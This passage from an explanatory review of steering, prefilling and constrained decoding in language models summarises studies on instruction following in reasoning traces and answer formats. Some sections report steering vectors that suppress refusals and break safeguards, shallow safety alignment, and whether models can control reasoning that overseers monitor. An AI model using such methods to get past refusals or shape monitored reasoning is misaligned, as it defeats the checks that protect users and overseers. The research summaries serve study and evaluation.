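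The vector for plain answers came from activations that an instruction of this kind had produced. The instruction therefore moved the model in a useful direction, but apparently not far enough to overcome the habit. Unlike an instruction, a vector can be scaled up, and Zhu and Zhu tried strengths up to ten times the average length of an activation. Boosting the attention an instruction receives comes close to scaling it.

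Steering did better than prompting here, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The prompt was a single sentence asking for the final answer "in plain text". It didn't mention \boxed{} or give an example, and Zhu and Zhu tuned the layer and strength of the vector but not the wording of the prompt. On the other three tasks, prompting did well at sentiment and politeness, while steering gave stronger control over refusals.

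### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that steering puts a model into internal states that no prompt can reach. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. The reachable activations are therefore isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves an activation off its point, and the probability that it lands exactly on another reachable point is zero.

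That last step is less obvious for real steering vectors than for random ones, because real ones come from the model's own activations and might be special. Mishra and colleagues therefore consider the distance between a steered activation and the activation from any candidate prompt, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all possible weights or zero only for a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which it isn't zero. They also prove that a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to produce a match at the next.

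Tests of this idea used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and vectors that suppress refusals or induce an evil persona. An algorithm called SipIt can recover a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one that matches, and moving on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. Choosing the token with the closest activation at each position instead usually gave back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

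SipIt only considers prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the question. With 32 or more, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. This suggests the examples and the vector got past the refusal in different ways. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the measured distance includes everything a long prefix changes, including changes unrelated to refusing.

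They conclude that breaking a model's safeguards by steering doesn't show that a user could break them with text. In one result that directly supports this, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations never complied with a harmful request when its reply had to start with "Here", but steering succeeded 91% of the time.

The proof tells us little about behaviour because it concerns only whether internal states are exactly equal. It applies even to a vector too small to change a single word of the reply. It doesn't cover the rounding in real hardware, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how closely a prompt could match the steered state. They also write that no real prompt exhibits the steered model's behaviour, but this doesn't follow, because different internal states can produce the same text. In the example about Peru, an instruction and a vector each gave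 "{" a probability of 10.7%.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes examples in the prompt and steering vectors as two ways of changing how strongly a model believes in a concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of adding examples follows an S-shaped curve, and steering shifts that curve. Mishra and colleagues object that the two methods are not equivalent inside the model. They may be right, but a theory can predict the model's behaviour without that equivalence.

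The argument also doesn't conflict with Zhu and Zhu's theorem. Zhu and Zhu start from a prompt and find a vector that reproduces the output of one attention head, while Mishra and colleagues start from a steered activation and show that no prompt reproduces it exactly. Both results can hold for the same edit. In the numerical example, perhaps no real token would have both the altered token's weight of 4 and its value of 5, yet the head's output was 3 either way. The papers would contradict each other only if Zhu and Zhu claimed that steering and prompting could match in every activation, which they don't.

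When using steering to learn about a prompted model, how close the steered and prompted states are matters more than whether they are identical. *Steer Like the LLM* provides a useful baseline by measuring how much the activations differ between two instructions that ask for the same trait in different words. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, PSR in all layers was closer to the prompted activations than a reworded instruction was, from layer 10 onwards.

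## Writing the first words of the reply

Prefix Steering changes the activations only at the start of a reply. Prefilling also intervenes there, but with text. Someone writes the first tokens of the reply, and the model continues from them. Prefilling doesn't require choosing a vector, layer or steering strength, and it can work where an instruction fails. It does badly when the forced opening replaces something the model needed to write first, such as the working for a maths problem.

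### What the model samples

Call the request x and the prefill s, and suppose that s has k tokens. The model generates the rest of the reply, y, with the probability

P(y | x, s) = Π_{t>k} p(y_t | x, s, y_{k+1}, …, y_{t−1})

Each factor is an ordinary next-token probability from the softmax. Without a prefill, the probability of a reply that happens to begin with s has one more factor:

P(s, y | x) = P(s | x) · P(y | x, s)

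Prefilling replaces P(s | x) with 1 and leaves the other factor alone. In the Peru example, "{" had a probability of 1.6% before the user mentioned JSON. A researcher could sample thousands of replies and keep only the one in 63 that began with "{". Their continuations would have the same distribution as those from a prefilled "{". (This holds at any temperature above zero, provided the tokenizer splits the prefill into the tokens the model would have produced.)

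A prefill can also be so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling would produce it. The formula still applies, but the model has had little training on what follows such an opening, so the continuation is harder to predict.

### Where the text goes in the template

A prefill goes directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, with no end-of-turn marker after it, so the model continues the same turn. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, the returned reply is the prefill followed by the model's continuation. Anyone scoring such replies has to decide whether to count the prefill, because a program that checks whether a reply starts with "{" will pass every reply prefilled with "{".

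Putting words into an earlier assistant turn is different from writing the first words of the reply. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in one experiment, inserting a complete assistant reply and then having the user ask for a final answer. The model writes that answer in a new turn, so the inserted text can influence the answer but doesn't fix any part of it.

In a reasoning model, the assistant's turn consists of a thinking block, enclosed by opening and closing markers, followed by the answer. *When2Think* (2026) gives this as the general format, with markers that vary between model families. The next section covers text placed just after the opening marker, which becomes the start of the reasoning. To write the first words of the answer, one must first supply a complete thinking block, usually an empty one.

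Some models have a built-in setting that turns off reasoning with a prefill of this kind. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how Qwen3's chat template writes an empty thinking block at the start of the assistant's turn when a developer turns thinking off. Qwen3's developers trained it to answer directly after such a block, but a model that has only learned to reason first has not been trained to do this.

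### Why a few tokens have so much effect

A model processes prefilled tokens exactly as it does its own and keeps no separate record of which are which. (Some models can nonetheless detect text that they would have been unlikely to write, as a later section describes.)

Because the model was trained on continuous text, it then tends to continue in a way that fits the opening. An object that starts with "{" usually continues with a field name in quotation marks. In the Peru example, the model usually began with "Sure" instead of "{", even though the user had asked for JSON. Once "{" is in place, "Sure" becomes very unlikely, because it rarely follows "{" in text. The instruction and the prefill both make JSON more likely, but the prefill also supplies the opening character, which the instruction alone usually failed to produce.

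Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training can mainly affect the first few tokens of a reply, partly because models learn in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun. How far into the reply the effect extends depends on the training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training order suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

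### Asking and forcing on multiple-choice questions

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of a request with a prefill. It tests eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks.

Multiple-choice evaluations commonly read each answer from the logits for the first token of the reply, which takes little compute. This method ignores everything except the option labels (A, B, C and D, for example) and picks the label with the highest logit. It can go wrong in two ways. If the model is about to write "The correct answer is C", most of the probability is on "The", and the logits of the labels at that point may be poor predictors of the eventual choice. A high logit for "A" may also mean only that the reply is about to begin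 "A possible answer could be C".

Each model received every question under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the question and options. The second added a request to answer only with one of the options. The third omitted this request and instead began the reply with the neutral prefill "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

Prefilling raised average accuracy in all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. The table shows averages over the 14 benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. It leaves out Zephyr 7B and Phi-4, which gained 3.4 and 7.3 points from prefilling, because their scores on three benchmarks appear to be swapped.

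| Model | Question alone (%) | Change from asking | Change from prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.9 | +23.1 | +25.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 50.4 | +8.0 | +14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | +0.8 | +6.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 70.6 | −4.1 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 73.2 | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 73.3 | −4.0 | +1.8 |

Gemma 2 9B had the largest gain, 25.9 points, but a plain request alone produced 23.1 of them, so forcing added little. Forcing made more of a difference in the other models, and in three of them the request lowered accuracy. Part of that loss comes from ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions on which the request lowered the three models' accuracy by 16 to 20 points. For Qwen2 7B, ARC-Easy accounts for the whole loss.

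Asking beat prefilling in 6 of the 84 combinations of model and benchmark behind the table, and tied with it in five. Two of the six differences were sizeable. On MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.7% when asked and 82.5% when prefilled. On Moral Stories, Gemma 2 9B scored 91.6% when asked and 87.3% when prefilled. Both interventions lowered the score in a few cases, but only Gemma 7B on Moral Stories had a large drop under both, from 77.5% to 65.7% when asked and 64.3% when prefilled.

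### Better answers or better reading

A higher score could mean that the model chose better answers or that the researchers identified its choices more accurately. To distinguish between these explanations, Cappelletti and colleagues also recorded the most likely first token from the entire vocabulary on four of the benchmarks.

Without a prefill, Gemma 2 9B began its replies with "The", never with an option label. Taking its highest-ranked label anyway gave 33.9% accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. With the prefill, 99.2% of its first tokens were labels, and accuracy rose to 72.1%. The request alone gave 70.2%. The model could evidently answer these questions without the prefill, but the baseline method did not capture its answers.

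Qwen2 7B already began with a label on 86% to 96% of the questions in these benchmarks, so the prefill had little to correct and changed its accuracy by only −0.1 to +1.0 points. Most of the improvement in the study therefore probably comes from reading the models' answers more accurately. The reading can still be accurate when the first token is invalid. On the science questions in SciQ, Llama 3.1 8B began with a label only 2.4% of the time, but its highest-ranked label was right on 97.1% of the questions.

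Getting any valid label helps someone who needs output that a program can parse. With the prefill, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of valid first tokens on MMLU rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. But the prefill was less reliable in other models. Phi-4 still produced a valid label on only 41.2% of the MMLU questions, and Ministral 8B's rate on Social IQa, a test of social common sense, fell from 94.3% to 71.5%. One reason may be that the prefill ended with a space. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a trailing space can leave the model at an unusual boundary between tokens. This test did not include the written request, so it doesn't show how often asking would have produced a valid label.

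Cappelletti and colleagues also gave the prefill an advantage by choosing its wording after preliminary trials, while they tested just one wording of the request. The prefill's wording probably matters little, though, because ten different prefills gave similar averages in most cases. Prefilling also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error, which measures the gap between the two, fell from 0.206 to 0.129.

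As a final check, the models answered the questions freely, and another language model identified the option given in each reply. The prefilled first token was about as accurate as this slower method on most benchmarks, but noticeably worse on MathQA and ARC-Challenge when Llama 3.1 70B identified the options. Those two benchmarks require calculation or several steps of reasoning, which a model cannot write out if it must give its answer in the first token.

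### When the model needs room to work

Newer models lose much more accuracy when forced to answer immediately. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, all with thinking mode switched off. In one condition, they prompted the model to give the final answer directly, without reasoning. In another, they began the reply with "The answer is" and an opened \boxed{, so the next token had to start the answer. The open-ended questions came from two sets of maths problems. The table gives average accuracy for the four models.

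| Type of question | Thinking off only (%) | With strict request (%) | With prefilled answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

Prefilling ranked last on multiple-choice questions in Lei and colleagues' study, but it usually ranked first in Cappelletti and colleagues' study. The baselines explain much of the difference. Cappelletti and colleagues read the first token in every condition, so no model could work anything out before answering. In their baseline, Lei and colleagues let the model write without a length limit and scored the answer at the end. A prefilled stem is a good way to read an immediate answer, but that answer can be much worse than one the model has worked out.

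With thinking mode off, the six models in the study (two of them closed) still reasoned in the visible text of 99.7% of their replies to open-ended questions. Under the strict request, 62% of replies still contained visible reasoning. A model can therefore keep some of its accuracy by reasoning despite the request. The prefill makes this harder because it puts the place for the answer before any reasoning.

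One of the test questions asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. If the width is w, then w² + 4w² = 125, so w is 5 and the area is 50. Qwen3-32B was told to answer without reasoning, but it wrote out this derivation before giving 50. With the prefill, it followed the instruction and immediately wrote the correct answer.

A reader might rate the prefilled replies somewhat higher than Lei and colleagues did, who counted only the answer in the first box, even if the model corrected itself later. In 16.6% of the prefilled replies to open-ended questions, a later box differed from the first, though sometimes the model had only written the same answer in a different form. Some models also began reasoning inside the box.

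In about a third of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's prefilled replies, the first box was empty, never closed or contained nothing that the scoring program could recognise as an answer. These replies counted as wrong, so part of the model's drop in score came from not completing the prefilled format. The prefilled runs also differed from the others in some settings, including sample sizes, length limits and the version of DeepSeek. These differences make the exact figures uncertain but are unlikely to explain a drop of 51 points on open-ended questions.

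### Thinking markers in the wrong place

Prefilling failed almost completely in an experiment that seemed well suited to it. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes an agent whose replies are programs. The model receives the beginning of a program in SPELL, a purpose-built language, and writes the rest, and the computer then runs the result. A prefill is the natural way to supply the beginning because the whole program then forms one continuous text. The alternative was to put the beginning in the user's message and require the model to return the rest through a tool call, a structured field separate from ordinary text.

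O'Connor tried both methods on tasks from Terminal-Bench, which involve working at a command line, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bug reports from software projects. With prefilling, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus together solved one task in 192 attempts. With tool calls, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each solved 12 of 32 Terminal-Bench tasks and 12 of 31 SWE-bench tasks, while Qwen3.7 Plus solved 13 and 5. The runs weren't matched, because the prefill tests came earlier and used an older Qwen model. For the other two models, the difference is still far too large to be due to chance.

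The model commonly wrote thinking tags inside the program, which made it unreadable to the interpreter. O'Connor suggests that tool calls helped because they kept the code separate from reasoning markers, stray pieces of the chat template and ordinary prose. But only 86 of the 192 prefilled attempts ended in a fatal error, so broken programs may not be the whole explanation. The language was also new to the models, and some wrote invalid programs even with tool calls.

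The misplaced tags make sense given how developers train reasoning models, which normally start their turn with a thinking block. If a prefill puts program text there instead, the model may either continue the program or open a thinking block, because setting the first tokens of a reply doesn't remove the model's tendency to reason before answering.

Closing the thinking block for the model doesn't always stop it from reasoning either. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models can resume their reasoning after a prefix meant to suppress it. The paper uses this behaviour by training models to answer easy questions directly after the prefix and keep reasoning on hard ones. The behaviour is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what a model answers without reasoning, because an empty thinking block doesn't guarantee that the model didn't reason before answering.

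*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) relies on such blocks to study whether models take "some" to mean "not all". Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking switch, gave that reading in 35.8% of answers after an inserted empty reasoning trace, close to the 38.8% in its normal mode without thinking. Many of the other open models in the study have no such switch and no training in answering after an empty block, so their answers without reasoning may partly reflect an unfamiliar format.

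The study also cut reasoning traces short at several points and forced an answer at each one. In Qwen3.5-9B, 1,163 of the traces about "some" produced an invalid answer at at least one point, and the analysis excluded them. The results therefore cover only traces that gave a valid answer at every point, and the model may interpret "some" differently in these than in the excluded traces.

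## When a reasoning model ignores an instruction but continues a forced opening

A reasoning model that writes its answer in capital letters when asked will usually still reason in ordinary English when asked to reason in capitals. But some of these models will reason in the requested form if someone writes the first token of the reasoning trace for them. Comparing the two cases shows where the instruction loses its effect.

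### Instructions about the reasoning itself

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paired 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with six kinds of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, use only capital letters, or use no commas. They ran every pair once with the instruction applied to the reasoning trace and once with it applied to reasoning the model had to write out in its visible reply.

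Across six open-weight models, 57.3% of the visible replies followed the rule, compared with 15.6% of the reasoning traces. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B wrote JSON in 75% of its visible replies.

Even 15.6% probably overstates how often the instructions worked. A model that always reasoned in English would pass 14 of the 52 language tests, because those 14 ask for English. About a fifth of ordinary traces already meet the word limits Kwon and colleagues set, without any instruction. A model that ignored every instruction could therefore score around 8%. Some models did follow the language instruction, though, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time.

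The models were probably not confused about which text the rule applied to. Kwon and colleagues gave three models a prompt that defined the reasoning as the text between the thinking markers, and compliance hardly changed. Telling the models they had failed and letting them try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. Much of this gain was in compliance with the word limit, since second attempts tended to be shorter anyway.

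CoT-Control, a benchmark that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues released in 2026, shows the same contrast between traces and answers with a wider range of instructions. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.) In a research note for the evaluation organisation METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) ran part of the benchmark on two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models, which followed an average of 2.9% of the instructions. Some failed traces mention the instruction. For example, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it should reason in French but did not. When told to put "meow" between all the words, it considered the idea but never started.

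Newer tests give similar results for most open-weight models. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, report ReasonIF scores of 13% for Qwen3-32B and 8% for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 model. The widest recent comparison comes from Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, who tested twelve open-weight models on eight instructions:

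- Three add something: start every sentence with a marker such as "BEEP", end every sentence with one, or number the sentences.
- Three change the style: write in capitals, in Spanish, or in leetspeak, which replaces certain letters with digits (4 for a, 3 for e).
- Two leave something out: avoid a particular word, or avoid all first-person words such as "I" and "my".

Scores run from 0 to 1. For instructions to add or restyle something, the score is roughly the share of the trace that complies, so ordinary English scores about 0.03 on an instruction to write in capitals. For instructions to leave something out, a trace scores 1 if it contains no violation and 0 otherwise.

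Average scores over the eight instructions range from 0.05 for Qwen3-32B to 0.52 for GLM-5.2. MiniMax-M3, the best open-weight model on IFBench, averaged only 0.17. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model that follows instructions well in its answers clearly won't always do so in its reasoning.

### A trace that almost always begins with "Okay"

Van Deventer and colleagues looked for the first token that broke the rule in each failed trace. They did this for capitals, leetspeak, sentence markers and numbering, where a program can check each token. About 98% of the failed traces broke the rule at the first token.

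Without an instruction, Qwen3-32B gives "Okay" a probability of 99.89% at the start of its reasoning, and OLMo 3.1 32B Think gives it 99.52%. Nearly all of the remaining probability goes to "Alright". The entropy of Qwen's first word, a measure of uncertainty defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, is about 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. "Okay" breaks the rules for capitals and leetspeak because it contains lowercase letters, and it is neither a marker nor a number.

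Adding an instruction to the prompt changes these probabilities, but not enough to make another opening likely. "Okay" drops to 99.40% in Qwen and 98.48% in OLMo, while "Alright" rises to 0.44% and 1.29%. All other tokens together get 0.16% and 0.23%, up from less than 0.01%. In Qwen, the odds of starting with one of these other tokens therefore rise at least sixteenfold, roughly the effect of adding 2.8 to each of their logits. Their logits would have to rise by about another 6.4 for them to be, together, as likely as "Okay".

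Van Deventer and colleagues also measured the instruction's effect on compliant tokens directly. At the first violation in each failed trace, they computed the next-token probabilities with and without the instruction, keeping any earlier tokens of the trace the same. In both models and on all four tasks, the instruction made compliant tokens more likely on average, but their combined probability stayed below 0.25% in every case.

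Sampling settings make such openings even rarer. If one token had all of the 0.25% and "Okay" had the remaining 99.75%, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would reduce that token's probability to about one in 22,000. As in the Peru example, the instruction has an effect that doesn't appear in the text.

GLM-5.2 has a less rigid opening. Its traces begin with "The question" 77.7% of the time without an instruction and 30.0% of the time with one. It also follows these instructions best of the three models, which fits the idea that a fixed opening makes instructions harder to follow, but three models are too few to establish this.

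### Writing the first token

If the model's opening prevents compliance, supplying a compliant one should help. Van Deventer and colleagues took the first 1 to 64 tokens of a compliant trace for the same question, placed them after the marker that opens the thinking block and let the model continue. They scored only the continuation. The table shows compliance when the prompt also contained the instruction.

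| Instruction | Qwen3-32B, no prefill | 1 token | 64 tokens | OLMo 3.1 32B, no prefill | 1 token | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker before each sentence | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Numbered sentences | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Marker after each sentence | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Capitals | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
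| Leetspeak | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Leave out a word | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No first person | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A single token raised the average over the eight tasks from 0.06 to 0.42 in Qwen3-32B, from 0.05 to 0.37 in Qwen3-14B, and from 0.03 to 0.40 in OLMo.

The model can write in leetspeak but almost never does so when instructed, almost entirely because it rarely produces a compliant opening. Such an opening has a probability below 0.25%, and the text that follows one scores 0.87, so one would expect about two compliant traces in a thousand when nobody supplies the opening.

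Prefilling one token does little to increase compliance when the marker goes at the end of a sentence, presumably because the first word can't show how the sentence should end. With a 64-token prefill, which is long enough to include some sentence endings, compliance rises to 0.86 in Qwen.

With the same prefill, the model complied more when the prompt included the instruction than when it didn't, so it was also doing more than continuing a pattern. The instruction had too little influence to change the opening but still affected the text that followed.

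Prefilling was less useful for GLM-5.2, which already averaged 0.63 in this experiment without it. Prefilling one token lowered the average to 0.52 and the score for numbered sentences from 0.77 to 0.05. It is unclear why. Prefilling 64 tokens raised the average to 0.70.

### Removing the usual first token

A prefill shows the model an example of the requested format, such as a first token in leetspeak. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore tried an intervention that gives no information about the format. They banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token of the trace, let the model choose any other token, and then let generation continue as usual.

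Banning the two tokens rescales the probabilities of all the others:

p′(i) = p(i) / (1 − p(Okay) − p(Alright))

With the Qwen figures above, the denominator is 0.0016, so every other token becomes about 600 times more likely, and their order stays the same. If the instruction has made a compliant token the best alternative to "Okay", that token now has a good chance of being chosen.

They combined the ban with a worked example in the prompt, consisting of a different question and a few sentences of compliant reasoning. The table gives average compliance over the eight tasks.

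| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Instruction, usual openings banned | 0.254 | 0.225 |
| Instruction and example | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Instruction and example, usual openings banned | 0.490 | 0.374 |

The Spanish results are the clearest evidence that the instruction had an effect all along. Banning the two words raised the Spanish score from 0.03 to 0.51 in Qwen and from 0.06 to 0.78 in OLMo. Nothing about the ban favors Spanish, so the choice of Spanish must have come from the instruction.

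For some tasks, the ban and the example work only together. Qwen's score for capitals was 0.03 with the example alone, 0.10 with the ban alone and 0.78 with both. The example probably moves a capitalised opening up to second place, behind "Okay", and the ban then removes "Okay". Without the example, another ordinary word replaces "Okay".

Combining the example with the ban doesn't always help. Qwen scored 0.69 on markers at the end of sentences with the example alone, but 0.38 with the ban added. It also never numbered its sentences with both, though it usually did when given the first token. Banning the habitual opening isn't enough if the next most likely tokens don't comply either.

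GLM-5.2 is missing from this experiment even though its weights are public. Van Deventer and colleagues ran it through a hosted service that didn't return the probabilities of reasoning tokens or let them ban any of those tokens. They tried discarding unwanted openings and sampling again, but this took too long.

### What a compliant trace costs

Van Deventer and colleagues scored compliance regardless of whether the final answer was correct. A trace can follow the instruction and still be useless as reasoning. When Nishimura-Gasparian trained GPT-OSS-120B to follow such instructions, the model put "meow" between its words but no longer reasoned coherently.

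Two earlier studies of reasoning in different languages measured the effect on accuracy. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, began the trace with a sentence in the requested language meaning "By request, I will start thinking in [that language]." On difficult competition problems, this raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. On easier school problems, the same model's accuracy did not fall (70.2% before, 71.7% after).

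*Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses openings of only a word or short phrase, such as "Primero" for Spanish and "Okay" for English. Four open-weight models solved maths problems written in various languages. On Spanish problems, they averaged 72.5% when the opening made them reason in Spanish and 88.0% when it made them reason in English. On Swahili problems, the figures were 25.9% for Swahili reasoning and 57.4% for English. The effect varied widely between models, and QwQ-32B did slightly better in Spanish (93.2% against 92.2%). Tam and colleagues also enforced the language by masking tokens. Accuracy did not differ significantly between masking and prefilling, which suggests that the loss comes from the language rather than the method of forcing it.

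These results suggest that not every failure to comply is a defect. Starting in English can lead to more correct answers, and training that rewards correct answers would then reinforce the habit. Kwon and colleagues suspect something similar, since reinforcement learning for reasoning puts little weight on the form of the trace.

### Adding compared with omitting

Prefilling one token helped with most instructions to add or restyle text, but not with the instruction to leave out a word. On that task, Qwen scored 0.25 without prefilling, 0.23 with one prefilled token and 0.32 with 64. OLMo's score stayed at about 0.05.

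The task itself explains much of this. "Okay" doesn't break a rule against using the word "uncertainty", so replacing it doesn't remove a violation. A compliant opening also gives the model no pattern to continue, because a few words without "uncertainty" look like any other text. As with other prohibitions, the model fails if it slips even once. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, GPT-OSS-20B avoided the word "overlap" until the very end of its reasoning.

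Avoiding the first person is a partial exception. Scores on this task rose with longer prefills, to 0.71 in Qwen and 0.20 in OLMo, perhaps because a model can continue an impersonal style. Banning the usual openings also raised Qwen's score from 0.14 to 0.47, and on average the ban alone helped Qwen slightly more on the two omission tasks than on the other six. The contrast between instructions to add and instructions to omit is therefore clear for short prefills but not for every change to the opening.

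Comparing the models also shows a difference between the two groups of tasks. The table shows results for some of the twelve models when given only the instruction in the prompt.

| Model | Numbered sentences | Capitals | Spanish | Leave out a word | No first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
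| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

When asked, Qwen3.6-27B reasons in Spanish almost perfectly but never manages to leave out a word. MiniMax-M3 does much better at omitting than at Spanish. Van Deventer and colleagues calculated rank correlations between tasks across all twelve models. A positive correlation means that models that do well on one task tend to do well on the other. The correlations among the six adding and restyling tasks were all positive and averaged 0.61. The two omission tasks had a correlation of 0.74 with each other. The correlations between the omission tasks and the other six ranged from −0.66 to 0.05 and averaged −0.29.

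The negative average is weak evidence that the two abilities conflict. With twelve models, a single rank correlation must be above about 0.59 or below about -0.59 to be statistically significant, and several of the models come from the same two families. Nishimura-Gasparian found that compliance with instructions of the same type tends to be correlated across eleven models, but with many exceptions.

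Some of the separation may come from models discussing the instruction in their traces. A trace that restates "avoid the word 'uncertainty'" breaks the instruction by using the word, whereas one that restates a request for Spanish can still largely comply. Nishimura-Gasparian reports that the Qwen3.5 and Kimi models discuss their instructions very often. In Van Deventer and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2-Thinking both scored zero on leaving out a word, even though the prompt also asked them not to mention the rule.

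A model can also score high on omission mostly because of how it normally writes. GLM-5.2 avoided the first person in 79% of its traces without any instruction and in 84% with one. Its score for leaving out a word rose from 0.37 to 0.69 with an instruction, which is better evidence of control.

### How much of the failure lies in starting

When Qwen and OLMo fail to follow instructions to add or restyle text, much of the failure comes from how they begin. The instruction shifts the probabilities in the right direction, but the model still starts with its habitual opening and continues in that style. When something else removes or replaces the opening, the model often does what the prompt asked.

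Models can also have trouble sustaining a format after they start it. Even after 64 compliant tokens, OLMo scored only 0.43 for sentence markers and 0.47 for numbering, so it often drifts back to ordinary text. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, GPT-OSS-20B began by alternating upper- and lowercase letters but later reverted to normal writing.

Training can correct both kinds of failure by changing very few tokens at a time. Yakovleva and colleagues used this procedure:

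1. Let the model write a trace, and find the first place where it breaks the instruction.
2. Replace the text there with the smallest correction that works, on average less than two tokens.
3. Let the model continue from the corrected text, and repeat until the whole trace complies.
4. Train the model to produce the corrections, while keeping its predictions for the text after them close to those of the original model.

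Repeating this as the model improved raised the ReasonIF score from 13% to 97% in Qwen3-32B and from 8% to 96% in the Nemotron model. On a set of olympiad problems given without any instruction about the reasoning, the trained Qwen model was 59% accurate and the original was 61% accurate.

Much depends on those few tokens. Qwen scored 87% after training on the corrections in a set of traces, but 40% after training to imitate the same traces in full. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded whole traces for complying, reached 64% and never produced a trace in JSON, because rewards can't reinforce an opening that the model almost never samples.

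Corrections also worked for the instruction to avoid commas, raising the share of Qwen's traces without them from 26% to 99%. A forced opening may do little for rules about leaving something out because it acts only at the start of the trace, whereas corrections apply at each point where the model breaks them.

The training carried over only partly to new instructions. On three instructions outside the training, such as comparing two approaches under set headings, Qwen's compliance rose from 2% to 68% with the fixed set of corrections but only to 34% with the repeated ones. Nishimura-Gasparian's much lighter training, on 240 examples with ReasonIF's instructions, raised average compliance on CoT-Control from 2.9% to 8.8%.

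A compliance score that depends so heavily on one habitual word may underestimate how much control models have over what they write in their reasoning. Researchers who oversee models by reading that reasoning have taken low compliance as a reassuring sign that models have little such control. That control may also grow, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase it.

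## Forbidding tokens that break a format

A prefill controls only the first tokens of a reply. Constrained decoding, or masking, checks every token, so it can guarantee valid structure in formats with exact rules, such as JSON. Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes the content worse.

### The masking algorithm

Someone first writes the format as a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. While the model generates, a parser (a program that reads text according to the grammar) tracks how far the reply has got through the format.

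1. Start the parser in its opening state, before any text.
2. Run the model to get the logits for the next token.
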